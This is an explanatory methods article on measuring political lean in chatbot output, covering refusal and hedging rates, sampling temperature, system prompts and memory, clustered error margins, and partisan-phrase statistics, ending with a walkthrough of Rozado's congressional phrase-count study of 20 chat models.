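The other models' outputs mildly supported both proposals, even though the proposals point in opposite political directions. This looks like simple agreement with the prompt. Grok's outputs took the conservative side both times, so its deviation on gender seems real, but the size of its deviation on crime and migration is less certain. The team has also not finished checking the labels against human judgement.

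The result applies to Swedish prompts and Swedish parties. In their two-language study *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) likewise call for measurements specific to each language and political context.

### Refusals, hedged answers and blanks

A model can favour one side by refusing to write for the other. Suppose it writes all 100 speeches requested for one party but only 60 of 100 for the other, and the finished speeches are equally partisan on average. A score that compares the average partisanship of each side's finished speeches will be zero, because the lean is entirely in the 40 refusals. Researchers should report refusals for each side alongside the score.

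In the Swedish study, refusals made up 0.9% of the texts overall and 2.9% for DeepSeek. Bruinsma and colleagues included refusals when calculating how often each model gave each type of answer, but left them out of the average positions because a refusal can't be scored on the −2 to +2 scale. They treated 1,952 blank answers separately. DeepSeek produced 1,720 of these, and nearly all of those had reached the length limit, so they were probably technical failures rather than refusals. Requesting blank answers again is better than dropping them, because some topics may cause more failures than others.

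A model can refuse prompts unequally for reasons other than political lean. In IssueBench, Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused positive prompts on 24 issues and negative prompts on only 4. The issues include white supremacy and domestic violence, which few people want a chatbot to praise. A comparison between parties should use issues on which they disagree.

Hedged answers follow the request but include some points from the other side. GPT-4o mini hedged most of its answers on 77 of the 212 issues in IssueBench when asked for positive texts, and on 86 when asked for negative ones. Hedging also affects phrase counts, since an essay in favour of repealing the estate tax will contain some Democratic phrases if its last paragraph summarises the Democratic case. Labelling hedged answers separately lets researchers see whether a moderate score comes from balanced texts or from strongly partisan texts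 that cancel out.

### Temperature and repeated answers

Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature *T*, it changes each token's probability *p* to:

*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

If a model gives "estate" a 6% probability and "death" 2% as the next word after a prompt, it writes "estate" three times as often as "death" at temperature 1 and nine times as often at 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so this model never writes "death tax" after that prompt. Phrase counts taken at temperature 0 can therefore miss wording that users see regularly. It is safer to collect several answers per prompt at the temperature users get, or at 1 if the developer does not publish it.

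Measuring stance seems to need fewer repeated answers per prompt. Röttger and colleagues compared one answer per IssueBench prompt with five and found that the results for each issue barely differed. Cutting the templates from 1,000 to 250 also changed little. They now recommend about 250 templates and one answer each at temperature 0, which costs about a twentieth as much. Their comparison supports using one answer more directly than it supports temperature 0, because they ran it at temperature 1. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that results on reasoning tasks still varied from run to run at that setting.

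### System prompts, web search and memory

In chat products, the developer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, and the user never sees them. *PoliticsBench* (2026) quotes a system prompt for Grok that allowed it to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format on subjective political questions. A test through the developer interface may leave this instruction out, which could help explain why Grok named a candidate so readily for Convovo.

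When a model searches the web, its answers can pick up the wording of its sources. In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included pages from X, the social network, in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. If a model reads a press release about the "death tax" and repeats the term, a phrase count partly measures the press release. Running the same prompts with search on and off shows how much of the score comes from the sources. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) made GPT 5.1 lean left or right by changing its system prompt and limiting its searches to partisan news sites. The study changed both together, so it does not show which mattered more.

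Researchers who make claims about what voters read need to collect text from the chat product itself, because copying its settings into a developer interface does not reliably reproduce its behaviour. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) varied system prompts and sampling settings but could not reliably reproduce the behaviour of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as users meet them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of shopping advice, found that ChatGPT's app and its developer interface had no source website in common for 60.9% of questions.

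Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, voting and local news through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. The team had two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rate each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without telling them whether memory was on.

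Asking twice in each setting separated the effect of memory from ordinary randomness. For example, if answers with and without memory differ by 0.6 points on average, and two answers in the same setting differ by 0.5, memory accounts for 0.1 points. The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

The average change is small, but some answers changed a lot. One Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the change seems to come from what the answers emphasised. They call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The analysis may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. An audit through a developer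 interface has no user history, so it will miss this effect.

### Why the topic counts and not the text

Even with nearly 150,000 texts, Bruinsma and colleagues could not establish which party the models were closest to, partly because they compared the models with the parties on only 97 proposals. Seventy-seven texts about the euro mostly show a model's position on the euro, and adding more of them reveals little about its lean on schools or crime.

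The margin of about one percentage point given earlier for a sample of 2,000 assumed independent answers. When answers about the same topic resemble each other, statisticians correct for it with the design effect, which *GYROval* gives as:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of answers per topic, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of texts by DEFF gives the number of independent texts that would be equally informative. With ρ at 0.3:

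| Topics | Answers per topic | Texts | Equivalent independent texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 157 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 166 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 |

Sampling ten times as many answers on the same topics adds almost no information, while doubling the number of topics nearly doubles the information without requiring more answers in total. In the first row, the margin of error grows from about one percentage point to four. A model whose answers sound Democratic 55% of the time would then be hard to distinguish from one with no lean.

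Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the margin of error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for this correction, cites corrected margins more than three times as wide as the usual ones. With fewer than about 50 topics, even the corrected margins tend to be too narrow. Researchers who want to generalise only to new prompts about the same topics can treat the prompt as the unit instead, but then they can't claim to have measured the model's lean on politics in general.

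*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying the choices that affect every answer, such as the temperature or the scoring method, and reporting how the result changes. For a lean score, that means repeating at least part of the test at another temperature, with web search switched on or off, and with a second set of neutral prompts.

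## Counting partisan phrases

Researchers can compare a model's answers with a reference corpus by counting phrases in both. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. It is harder to decide which phrases to count, since the Congressional Record contains millions, and how to turn the counts into one number.

### From Congress to newspapers

Most later work is modeled on Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper index. They counted phrases of two and three words because, as they explained in a 2006 working paper, most single words occur in too many contexts to reveal much about a speaker's politics, and longer phrases took more computing without making the index noticeably more precise. They then went through five steps.

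1. They cleaned the text of the 2005 Congressional Record and counted how often each member used every phrase.
2. They removed phrases that newspapers almost never print or print constantly. A two-word phrase had to appear in between 200 and 15,000 newspaper headlines from 2000 to 2005, and a three-word phrase in between 5 and 1,000. This got rid of procedural phrases from Congress and of everyday ones such as "third quarter".
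3. From what was left, they kept the 500 phrases of each length that best separated the parties.
4. For each of these 1,000 phrases, they fitted a straight line relating a member's use of the phrase to the member's ideology. They measured ideology by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 presidential vote in the member's district or state.
5. They counted the same phrases in the 2005 news coverage of 433 daily newspapers, and used the lines to find the ideology that best matched each paper's counts.

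Many phrases on the list were deliberate choices. "Personal accounts" was among the most Republican and "private accounts" among the most Democratic, and both referred to Bush's plan to reform Social Security, the public pension system. In a 2005 memo, the consultant Frank Luntz had told Republican candidates never to say "private accounts". Other phrases on the list reflected the events of one year or the interests of a few members. "Rosa Parks", the name of a civil rights activist who died in 2005, counted as Democratic, and "Grand Ole Opry", a country music show, as Republican.

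The last two steps are easier to follow with only two phrases. Suppose "death tax" and "estate tax" were the whole list, and that members whose districts gave Bush 25% of the vote said "death tax" 20% of the time, while those whose districts gave him 75% said it 80% of the time. The line through these points is:

share of "death tax" = −0.1 + 1.2 × Bush's share of the vote

A newspaper that prints "death tax" 35% of the time fits the line at (0.35 + 0.1) / 1.2, or 0.375. It writes like a member whose district gave Bush 37.5% of the vote. With 1,000 phrases, each gives its own answer, and the index combines them:

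*ŷ* = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²

Here *f*ₚ is phrase *p*'s share of all the listed phrases in the newspaper, and *a*ₚ and *b*ₚ are the intercept and slope of its line. The formula averages the phrases' separate estimates, weighting each by *b*ₚ². A phrase that members use equally often whatever their ideology has a slope of zero and no influence. Common partisan phrases have the steepest slopes and the most influence, which is how "African American" alone could push the *Chicago Defender* so far from every other paper.

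The index is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with their ideology was 0.61. Squaring that shows that ideology accounts for about 37% of the variation in the scores. If the index is equally noisy for newspapers, the other 63% of the variation in their scores is unrelated to slant. The average newspaper used the listed phrases more than 13,000 times in a year, so scores based on a few hundred short chatbot answers should be even noisier.

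Gentzkow and Shapiro also say that the index compares newspapers with one another, not with "true" or "unbiased" reporting. In their 2006 working paper, they reported that the average newspaper's language resembled that of a left-of-centre member of Congress. This doesn't show that newspapers' reporting was inaccurate or unfair, because the method doesn't establish that a member in the middle of Congress describes the world correctly. For the same reason, comparing a chatbot's language with that of Congress doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or fair.

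### Choosing phrases with the chi-square statistic

To find the phrases that best separated the parties, Gentzkow and Shapiro used Pearson's chi-square statistic, which measures how far a set of counts departs from what equal use by both sides would produce. If *r* and *d* are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and *r*′ and *d*′ are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length, the formula in the paper is:

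χ² = (*r* × *d*′ − *d* × *r*′)² / [(*r* + *d*)(*r* + *r*′)(*d* + *d*′)(*r*′ + *d*′)]

Take a bigram that Republicans used 90 times in 100,000 bigrams and Democrats used 10 times in 100,000.

1. The other bigrams number 99,910 for Republicans and 99,990 for Democrats.
2. The top of the fraction is (90 × 99,990 − 10 × 99,910)², which is 8,000,000², or 6.4 × 10¹³.
3. The bottom is 100 × 100,000 × 100,000 × 199,900, or about 2.0 × 10¹⁷.
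4. The result is about 0.00032.

This is far too small for a chi-square statistic because the printed formula omits the total count. The standard formula multiplies the fraction by that count, here 200,000, which gives about 64. Rozado also prints the formula without it. The omission doesn't affect rankings of phrases of one length, since the total is the same for all of them. It would matter when ranking two- and three-word phrases together or comparing the result with a statistical table.

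If both parties used a phrase at the same rate, its chi-square would exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time, so 64 is very strong evidence of a difference. But among 500,000 phrases that the parties used equally, as many as 25,000 could exceed 3.84 by chance. The statistic also treats each use of a phrase as independent, although one senator may repeat it dozens of times in a single speech. Requiring several speakers for each phrase, as described earlier for the longer congressional series, reduces this problem.

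Because the formula squares the difference, a high value doesn't show which party prefers the phrase. Researchers have to compare the two rates to find out.

### Rare words, common words and the log-odds ratio

Measures simpler than chi-square overrate either very common words or obscure ones. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed this in *Fightin' Words* with US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999–2000, a topic on which they already had a good idea of what a sensible list of partisan words would contain. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's gave lists full of very common words, with "to" and "my" as Democratic and "the" and "of" as Republican. Dividing one party's odds of using a word by the other's favoured obscure words. The odds of a Republican saying a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was even higher,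 at 7.4.

Researchers often respond by deleting common words and excluding words that appear fewer than a minimum number of times. Monroe and colleagues object to both. Deleting common words removes "her", which carries political meaning in a debate about abortion. Setting a minimum count doesn't solve the problem, because the most extreme ratios will then belong to words barely above the minimum.

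They recommend a log-odds ratio with a prior. The prior is a set of imaginary uses that researchers add to each party's real ones, in the proportions in which speakers use words generally. It represents a starting assumption that the parties talk alike. If *a* is the number of imaginary uses of the word and *a*′ is the number for all other words, then:

δ = log[(*r* + *a*) / (*r*′ + *a*′)] − log[(*d* + *a*) / (*d*′ + *a*′)]

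A positive δ means that Republicans use the word more, and a negative one that Democrats do. The next step is to divide δ by its approximate standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance:

*z* = δ / √[1 / (*r* + *a*) + 1 / (*d* + *a*)]

The table compares the measures on three invented words. Each party has spoken 100,000 words, and the prior adds another 100,000 to each party's total, divided among words in proportion to how often the two parties together use them.

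| | Republican uses | Democratic uses | Difference | Ratio | Chi-square | *z* with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan word | 90 | 10 | 80 | 9 | 64 | 5.5 |
| Rare word | 3 | 0 | 3 | Infinite | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Common word | 5,200 | 5,000 | 200 | 1.04 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

Ranking by difference puts the common word first, while ranking by ratio puts the rare word first. The prior adds 1.5 imaginary uses of the rare word to each side, which changes its counts from 3 and 0 to 4.5 and 1.5, so the ratio is no longer infinite. The rare word's δ is still 1.10, higher than the partisan word's 0.85. It moves down the list because it has so few uses that its standard error is about six times as large as the partisan word's.

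In the abortion speeches, the prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" on the Republican list with words such as "alive", "infant" and "brutal". It had almost no effect on topics with plenty of text and strong disagreement, such as defence after the invasion of Iraq, but it overrode the data on topics with very little text. Researchers choose the prior's strength. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) set the number of imaginary uses of each word equal to the word's full count in all the other text, which produces a cautious list.

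In the table, chi-square also ranks the rare word well below the partisan one. Monroe and colleagues found that it selects almost the same words as their *z* without a prior. The choice between the two methods probably matters little when picking 1,000 phrases from years of congressional speech. The prior is more useful when text is scarce, as it is for a small party or a single topic. Unlike chi-square, *z* shows which side a word belongs to.

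The same calculation can find the phrases that distinguish any two groups. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) compared five language models and found that GLM-4-32B used "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply" more often than the others. Such phrases have little to do with politics, which is a good reason to take the list of phrases from legislators rather than from differences between models.

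A word list that separates parties well can still fail when used for another purpose. *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable* (Parschan, 2026) tested 17 methods of placing political texts on a left–right scale. One of them starts from a short list of left and right words and scores other words by their similarity to those. This method placed the AfD, a far-right party, on the far right when the starting list was the German words for "left" and "right", but on the far left when the list came from Monroe and colleagues' method. The test used only 12 German election programmes, and Parschan offers it as an illustration. Still, it is a good reason to check where a method places parties with well-known positions before applying it to a chatbot.

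### Wordscores and systems with many parties

Political scientists developed a parallel method, Wordscores, that doesn't require dividing texts into two sides. *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced it to place party programmes on a scale. Wordscores starts from reference texts whose positions researchers take from another source, such as a survey of experts, and uses every word in those texts.

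Suppose reference text A has a position of −1 and reference text B a position of +1. The word "choice" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in A and 30 times in B.

1. Somebody who picks a use of "choice" at random, from equal amounts of both texts, has a 25% probability of having picked it from A and a 75% probability of having picked it from B.
2. The word's score is the average position weighted by those probabilities: 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5.
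3. The score of a new text is the average score of its words, counting each word as often as it occurs.

With five parties, the first step yields five probabilities and the other steps stay the same. Researchers can also give the same texts one set of positions on economic policy and another on social policy, then score each new text on both. Laver and colleagues used British party programmes from 1992 to score those from 1997, and also applied the method to Irish and German parties.

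Words that all parties use at the same rate score near the middle, and they make up most of any text, so the new texts' scores bunch together. To make them comparable with the reference texts, Laver and colleagues stretch the new scores until they are as spread out as the reference positions. This is reasonable for a new set of party programmes but could be very misleading for chatbots. If six chatbots wrote almost identically, stretching would spread them as widely as the parties, and tiny differences would look like the gap between socialists and conservatives. Laver and colleagues recommend always reporting the unstretched scores too, and these are the ones to use for chatbots.

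Like the simpler measures, Wordscores gives common words too much weight. Monroe and colleagues showed that, with two reference texts, a word's total influence is almost exactly proportional to the plain difference between its rates in the two texts. Parschan found that a small share of the Wordscores settings tested gave extremely unstable results.

Laver and colleagues advise using reference texts that have the same vocabulary and context as the texts to be scored, and warn against scoring speeches with election programmes. American evidence supports this advice. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), a score built on 1,000 congressional bigrams correlated at 0.849 with the voting positions of members of Congress but at only 0.225 with human ratings of television news.

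None of these methods takes account of what a sentence says about its subject. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) describes an early experiment with a program that guessed a speaker's party from weighted word counts. The program would assign a social democrat's speech that mentioned "immigration" to a right-wing party, even if the speech favoured immigration, presumably because right-wing parties used the word more. A chatbot asked to defend immigration could get a right-wing score for the same reason. Two-word phrases help somewhat, since "illegal aliens" reveals more about a speaker than "immigration" does, but a text that quotes "illegal aliens" to criticise the term still counts as using it.

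### Comparing the whole mix of phrases

Instead of adding up phrase scores, researchers can compare a model's whole mix of partisan phrases with each party's. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which shows how far apart two frequency distributions are. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the average of *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no phrase in common. A phrase that one side never uses adds nothing to that side's sum, so the result is still defined when some counts are zero.

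Take a list of only four phrases, with invented frequencies:

| Phrase | Democrats | Republicans | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Minimum wage | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Death tax | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Border security | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

1. The averages of the model and the Democrats are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15.
2. The Democrats' sum is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.35) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.15), or about 0.037. The model's sum, worked out the same way, is about 0.033. Half of each gives a divergence of about 0.035 bits.
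3. The averages of the model and the Republicans are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The two sums are about 0.132 and 0.117, so the divergence is about 0.125 bits.
4. The lean score is the divergence from the Democrats minus the divergence from the Republicans: 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09.

Rozado defines the score for chatbots this way, with negative values meaning closer to the Democrats. In this example the divergence between the parties is 0.28 bits, so a text with exactly the Democrats' mix of phrases would score −0.28, and the model's score of −0.09 is about a third of that. A different list of phrases would change the divergence between the parties, so scores from studies with different lists are not comparable unless researchers rescale them by that divergence.

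This measure needs only party labels, while Gentzkow and Shapiro's index also needs a measure of each legislator's ideology. However, this measure pools all the speech from each party, so a member who talks ten times as much as a colleague gets ten times the weight.

Both methods measure only the mix of partisan phrases, not how many there are. A model that writes "estate tax" three times and "death tax" twice in a million words gets the same score as one that writes them 3,000 and 2,000 times, though readers of the first model would rarely see a partisan phrase. Reporting the number of partisan phrases per 1,000 words next to the lean score helps show this difference and how much evidence the score rests on.

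### When chance looks like partisanship

Even groups that speak identically will appear to differ when there are many possible phrases and not much text. If both parties are equally likely to use a phrase, and it occurs four times in the corpus, the probability that all four uses come from the same party is one in eight. With 80,000 such phrases, about 10,000 would appear to be used by only one party.

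To measure how much this matters, Gentzkow and colleagues needed a precise definition of partisanship. They defined it as how easily an observer could guess a speaker's party after hearing a single phrase. The observer knows how often each party uses every phrase, and begins by thinking the two parties equally likely. If *r*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are now the shares of Republican and Democratic speech that phrase *i* makes up, then on hearing it the observer gives the speaker this probability of being a Republican:

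ρᵢ = *r*ᵢ / (*r*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ)

This is the same probability that Wordscores calculates for two reference texts. Partisanship is the probability that the observer gives, on average, to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σ *r*ᵢ ρᵢ + ½ Σ *d*ᵢ (1 − ρᵢ)

Partisanship is 0.5 when the parties speak identically and 1 when they have no phrase in common. For the Democrats and Republicans in the four-phrase table, ρ is 0.2 for the first two phrases and 0.8 for the others, which gives a partisanship of 0.68.

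Putting the observed frequencies into the formula for π gives an estimate that is too high, because this method uses the same speech both to decide which party a phrase belongs to and to test how well the phrase reveals the party. Suppose the parties speak identically and every phrase in the corpus occurs exactly twice, spoken by two different people. For about half of the phrases, both speakers belong to the same party, so the formula treats the phrase as proof of party and gives 1. For the rest, the speakers belong to different parties and the formula gives 0.5. The estimate averages 0.75, although the true value is 0.5.

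Gentzkow and colleagues' first remedy, the leave-out estimator, assesses each speaker using a ρ calculated from everybody else's speech. In the example, leaving out one speaker's use of a phrase leaves a single use by somebody else, who is equally likely to belong to either party. The guess is therefore right half the time, and the estimate is 0.5, the correct value.

The leave-out estimator can't adjust for other differences between speakers, such as their state or gender. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore prefer a second method, which fits a statistical model to all the speech and penalizes each difference between the parties that the model includes. A phrase counts as partisan only if treating it as partisan improves the fit by more than the penalty. Monroe and colleagues had earlier used a prior that works the same way. With it, they found almost no partisan words in senators' speeches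 congratulating sports teams, where there should be few.

To check whether a method counts chance differences as partisanship, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned members of Congress to parties at random and repeated the calculation. The true partisanship of these random parties is 0.5, so any departure from 0.5 is error. The naive estimate was far above 0.5, and it rose and fell over the decades much as it did with the real party labels. Both corrected methods gave estimates close to 0.5.

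The correction changed the historical conclusion. The naive estimate showed congressional speech as more partisan in the distant past than it is today. An earlier index by Jensen and colleagues had also suggested that polarisation used to be at least as high as now, but it also showed large differences between shuffled parties. The corrected estimates are low and fairly steady from 1873 until the early 1990s, then rise steeply. An observer hearing one minute of speech would have guessed the speaker's party correctly 57% of the time in 1989–1990, compared with 73% in 2007–2009.

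Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, reached a similar result with a different method. Their model placed senators on a line by their choice of words within each topic. It didn't use party labels, so it couldn't pick out phrases that happened to match them. Before the 1990s, the average Democrat and the average Republican were in almost the same place. The gap then grew quickly and peaked around 2010. This supports the correction, but it can't reveal errors in the data because the model used the same collection of speeches.

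Dropping rare phrases, the usual precaution, doesn't fully correct the naive estimate. Gentzkow and colleagues found that a substantial error remained even after they excluded 99% of phrases. They also found that the rise in partisanship came from a small minority of very partisan phrases, while even a phrase at the 99th percentile of partisanship changed little. This is encouraging for studies that use a list of 1,000 phrases, provided the list includes the very partisan ones.

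The same error can affect a chatbot's lean score. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that it arises in any measure that treats observed frequencies as the true ones, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Chance differences make any two distributions look further apart than they are, especially when samples are small. Much of this error cancels out when researchers subtract one party's divergence from the other's, but only if they have similar amounts of text from both. Otherwise, the party with less text will seem further from the model, and the model will seem to lean towards the other party.

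Researchers can adapt the leave-out idea and the shuffling test to chatbots. They can choose the partisan phrases using half of the legislators and calculate the parties' frequencies from the other half, so that a phrase chosen by luck will usually look neutral. They can also shuffle the party labels a hundred times, build a new list each time and score the same chatbot answers with it. They should shuffle the labels by speaker rather than by speech, because otherwise one member's favourite phrase would be split between the parties and the test would underestimate how large a score chance can produce. If the shuffled scores mostly fall between −0.03 and +0.03, a score of −0.09 with the real labels is unlikely to come from chance patterns in the reference corpus, though it could still come from the prompts.

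## The first phrase-count test of chatbots

In January 2025 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published a report in which Rozado scored chatbots by their use of congressional phrases. A nearly identical version appeared as a research paper two months later. As far as Rozado knew, nobody had applied the method to AI before.

### How the test worked

1. Rozado collected remarks from the Congressional Record for 2010 to 2022 and removed 409 words that are common in English, such as "and", or overused in Congress, such as "chairman".
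2. The chi-square statistic picked out the bigrams that best separated the parties.
3. To get rid of phrases that people rarely use outside Congress, Rozado sampled 5,000 *New York Times* articles from each year and kept only bigrams among the 200,000 most frequent in that sample. The 100 most frequent also went, since many were generic terms such as city names.
4. The final list had 1,000 bigrams for each party. The Democratic ones included "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican ones "southern border", "religious freedom" and "government spending".
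5. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics. A typical prompt began, "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning", and ended with the topic.
6. Each model also wrote 15 texts about each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, Supreme Court justices, journalists and leaders of Western countries. One prompt asked for the most important facts about the person.
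7. The lean score was the difference between two Jensen-Shannon divergences, as defined earlier, with negative values meaning closer to the Democrats.

This comes to 810 policy texts and 4,350 commentaries on public figures for each model. The commentaries make up about 84% of the texts, though readers of the study might assume that the score mostly reflects policy advice.

The 20 chat models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok Beta. Rozado also tested six base models and two experimental models from earlier work, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had been further trained on politically one-sided text.

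### What the phrase count found

All 20 chat models used language closer to that of congressional Democrats. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. In the Manhattan Institute version, Rozado adds that two other ways of comparing the phrase counts gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT provide a useful check on the score because their political lean is known in advance. The score put both on the correct side, but LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. Perhaps LeftwingGPT was the more extreme of the two. Rozado suggests that Republicans in Congress may use less common phrases than Democrats do, so that even a right-wing writer of ordinary English would use few of them.

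### The check against news outlets

To validate the score, Rozado applied it to a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. AllSides, a company that rates outlets' politics, had placed each outlet in one of five categories from left to right. The correlation between the scores and the ratings was 0.80, much higher than the 0.225 in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, which scored single television segments rather than a year of an outlet's articles.

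Each data point was one outlet in one year, so an outlet could appear up to seven times. Since an outlet's politics seldom change much from year to year, the 300 or so points are closer to 48 separate cases than to 300.

The correlation shows that the score puts news outlets in roughly the right order, but not which score means "no lean". If every outlet's score moved 0.1 towards the Democrats, the correlation would still be 0.80, but several conservative outlets might appear to lean left. The claim that all 20 chat models lean left depends on where zero is, which this check doesn't test.

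### Three other measures

Rozado compared the phrase count with three other measures:

| Measure | What it used | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan phrases | All the texts | Closer to Democrats | Slightly closer to Democrats |
| Policy positions | The policy recommendations | Mostly left-leaning | Mostly left-leaning, but generally less so |
| Sentiment | The texts about public figures | More positive about figures on the left | The same, but much less so |
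| Questionnaires | Three political tests, ten times each | Left of centre | Close to the centre |

Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the sentiment of each text about a public figure as negative, neutral or positive. Rozado took most of the figures' political affiliations from Wikipedia, and those of the journalists from a list in *Politico*. The questionnaires were the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the models' answers to the permitted options, with occasional mistakes.

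For chat models, all four measures indicate a left lean. This is better evidence than the phrase count alone, because common words alone can't produce a left-leaning policy label or a warmer tone towards Democrats. But the measures are less independent than they look, because the first three use the same texts, so a slanted set of prompts could affect them all, and two rely on the same AI judge, which may misplace the centre. A request to "refine" policy may also lead models to propose new government programmes, which a judge could label left-leaning. The sentiment gap could partly reflect the people on the list, for example if more of those on one side had been involved in scandals. Questionnaire scores also depend partly on who seems to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel later showed.

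Base models score near the centre on questionnaires but slightly left on the other measures. Rozado suspects that their incoherent answers explain the difference. A model that picks questionnaire options at random will usually end up near the centre, whatever its lean. Rozado tried to reduce this problem by starting the prompt with a few neutral questions and answers as examples, but some of the noise probably remained.

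### The combined ranking

Rozado also combined the four measures into one ranking. Because they use different scales, each result first became a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the model's result on one measure, μ is the average result across models, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results vary. If the average phrase score were −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a model at −0.09 would have a z-score of −1.5. The average of a model's four z-scores determined its place in the ranking.

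Google's Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased chat model, followed by Grok Beta and Mistral 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth and GPT-4o seventeenth. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were last. Even the top-ranked chat models leaned moderately left. All the base models scored as less biased than Gemma, while LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT were the most extreme.

Rozado warns that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking. A z-score compares models with one another, so an average of zero means a typical lean among those models, not neutrality. It also exaggerates small differences, as the stretching in Wordscores does, so tiny gaps in phrase scores could count as much as large gaps in sentiment.

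Four of the five models ranked least biased were also small, with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Small models of that period often wrote poorly, which could have hidden some of their lean, as Rozado suspects happened with base models. But size can't explain the whole ranking, because the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma ranked sixteenth.

### Lean or ordinary English?

The most serious objection to the phrase count is that some Democratic phrases in Congress, such as "health insurance", "domestic violence" and "unemployment benefits", are also the normal names for things that people of any party discuss. Republican phrases such as "fiscal year", "marine corps" and "balanced budget" may come up less often outside politics. Rozado offers this only as a speculative explanation for the gap between LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, but it applies equally to the 20 chat models. *Prioritize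 Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites the congressional comparison in its review of evidence for a left lean without mentioning the problem.

The four-phrase example in the previous section shows how much this could matter. The model there used Democratic phrases 60% of the time and scored −0.09. If people writing ordinary English also use them 60% of the time, they would get the same score, and the model's wording would show no lean beyond ordinary usage. A model that used them 70% of the time, split evenly between the two phrases, would score −0.18, but only half of that would be lean beyond ordinary usage.

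The *New York Times* filter doesn't solve the problem. It removes phrases that are rare outside Congress, but "health insurance" and "fiscal year" can both pass even if one is ten times as common as the other. The filter may make the problem worse if the newspaper avoids some Republican terms, because less distinctive terms would then take their place. The cut-off of 200,000 phrases is generous, so this effect is probably small.

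The results for base models fit the objection fairly well. A base model learns to continue web text, so its phrases should be closer to ordinary written English than a chat model's. If the base models' mild Democratic score reflects ordinary usage, only the difference between the base and chat models' scores is evidence of a lean from later training. But incoherent writing could also have made the base models' scores milder, and web text may have a lean of its own.

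The best way to settle the matter would be to have people from both parties answer the same prompts. Suppose Democrats' answers averaged −0.20 and Republicans' averaged −0.04. A chatbot at −0.12 would be halfway between them, even though its score is negative. If Republicans' answers averaged +0.15 instead, the same chatbot would be much closer to the Democrats. These answers would also show how people write when they explain policy to a reader rather than speak in Congress.

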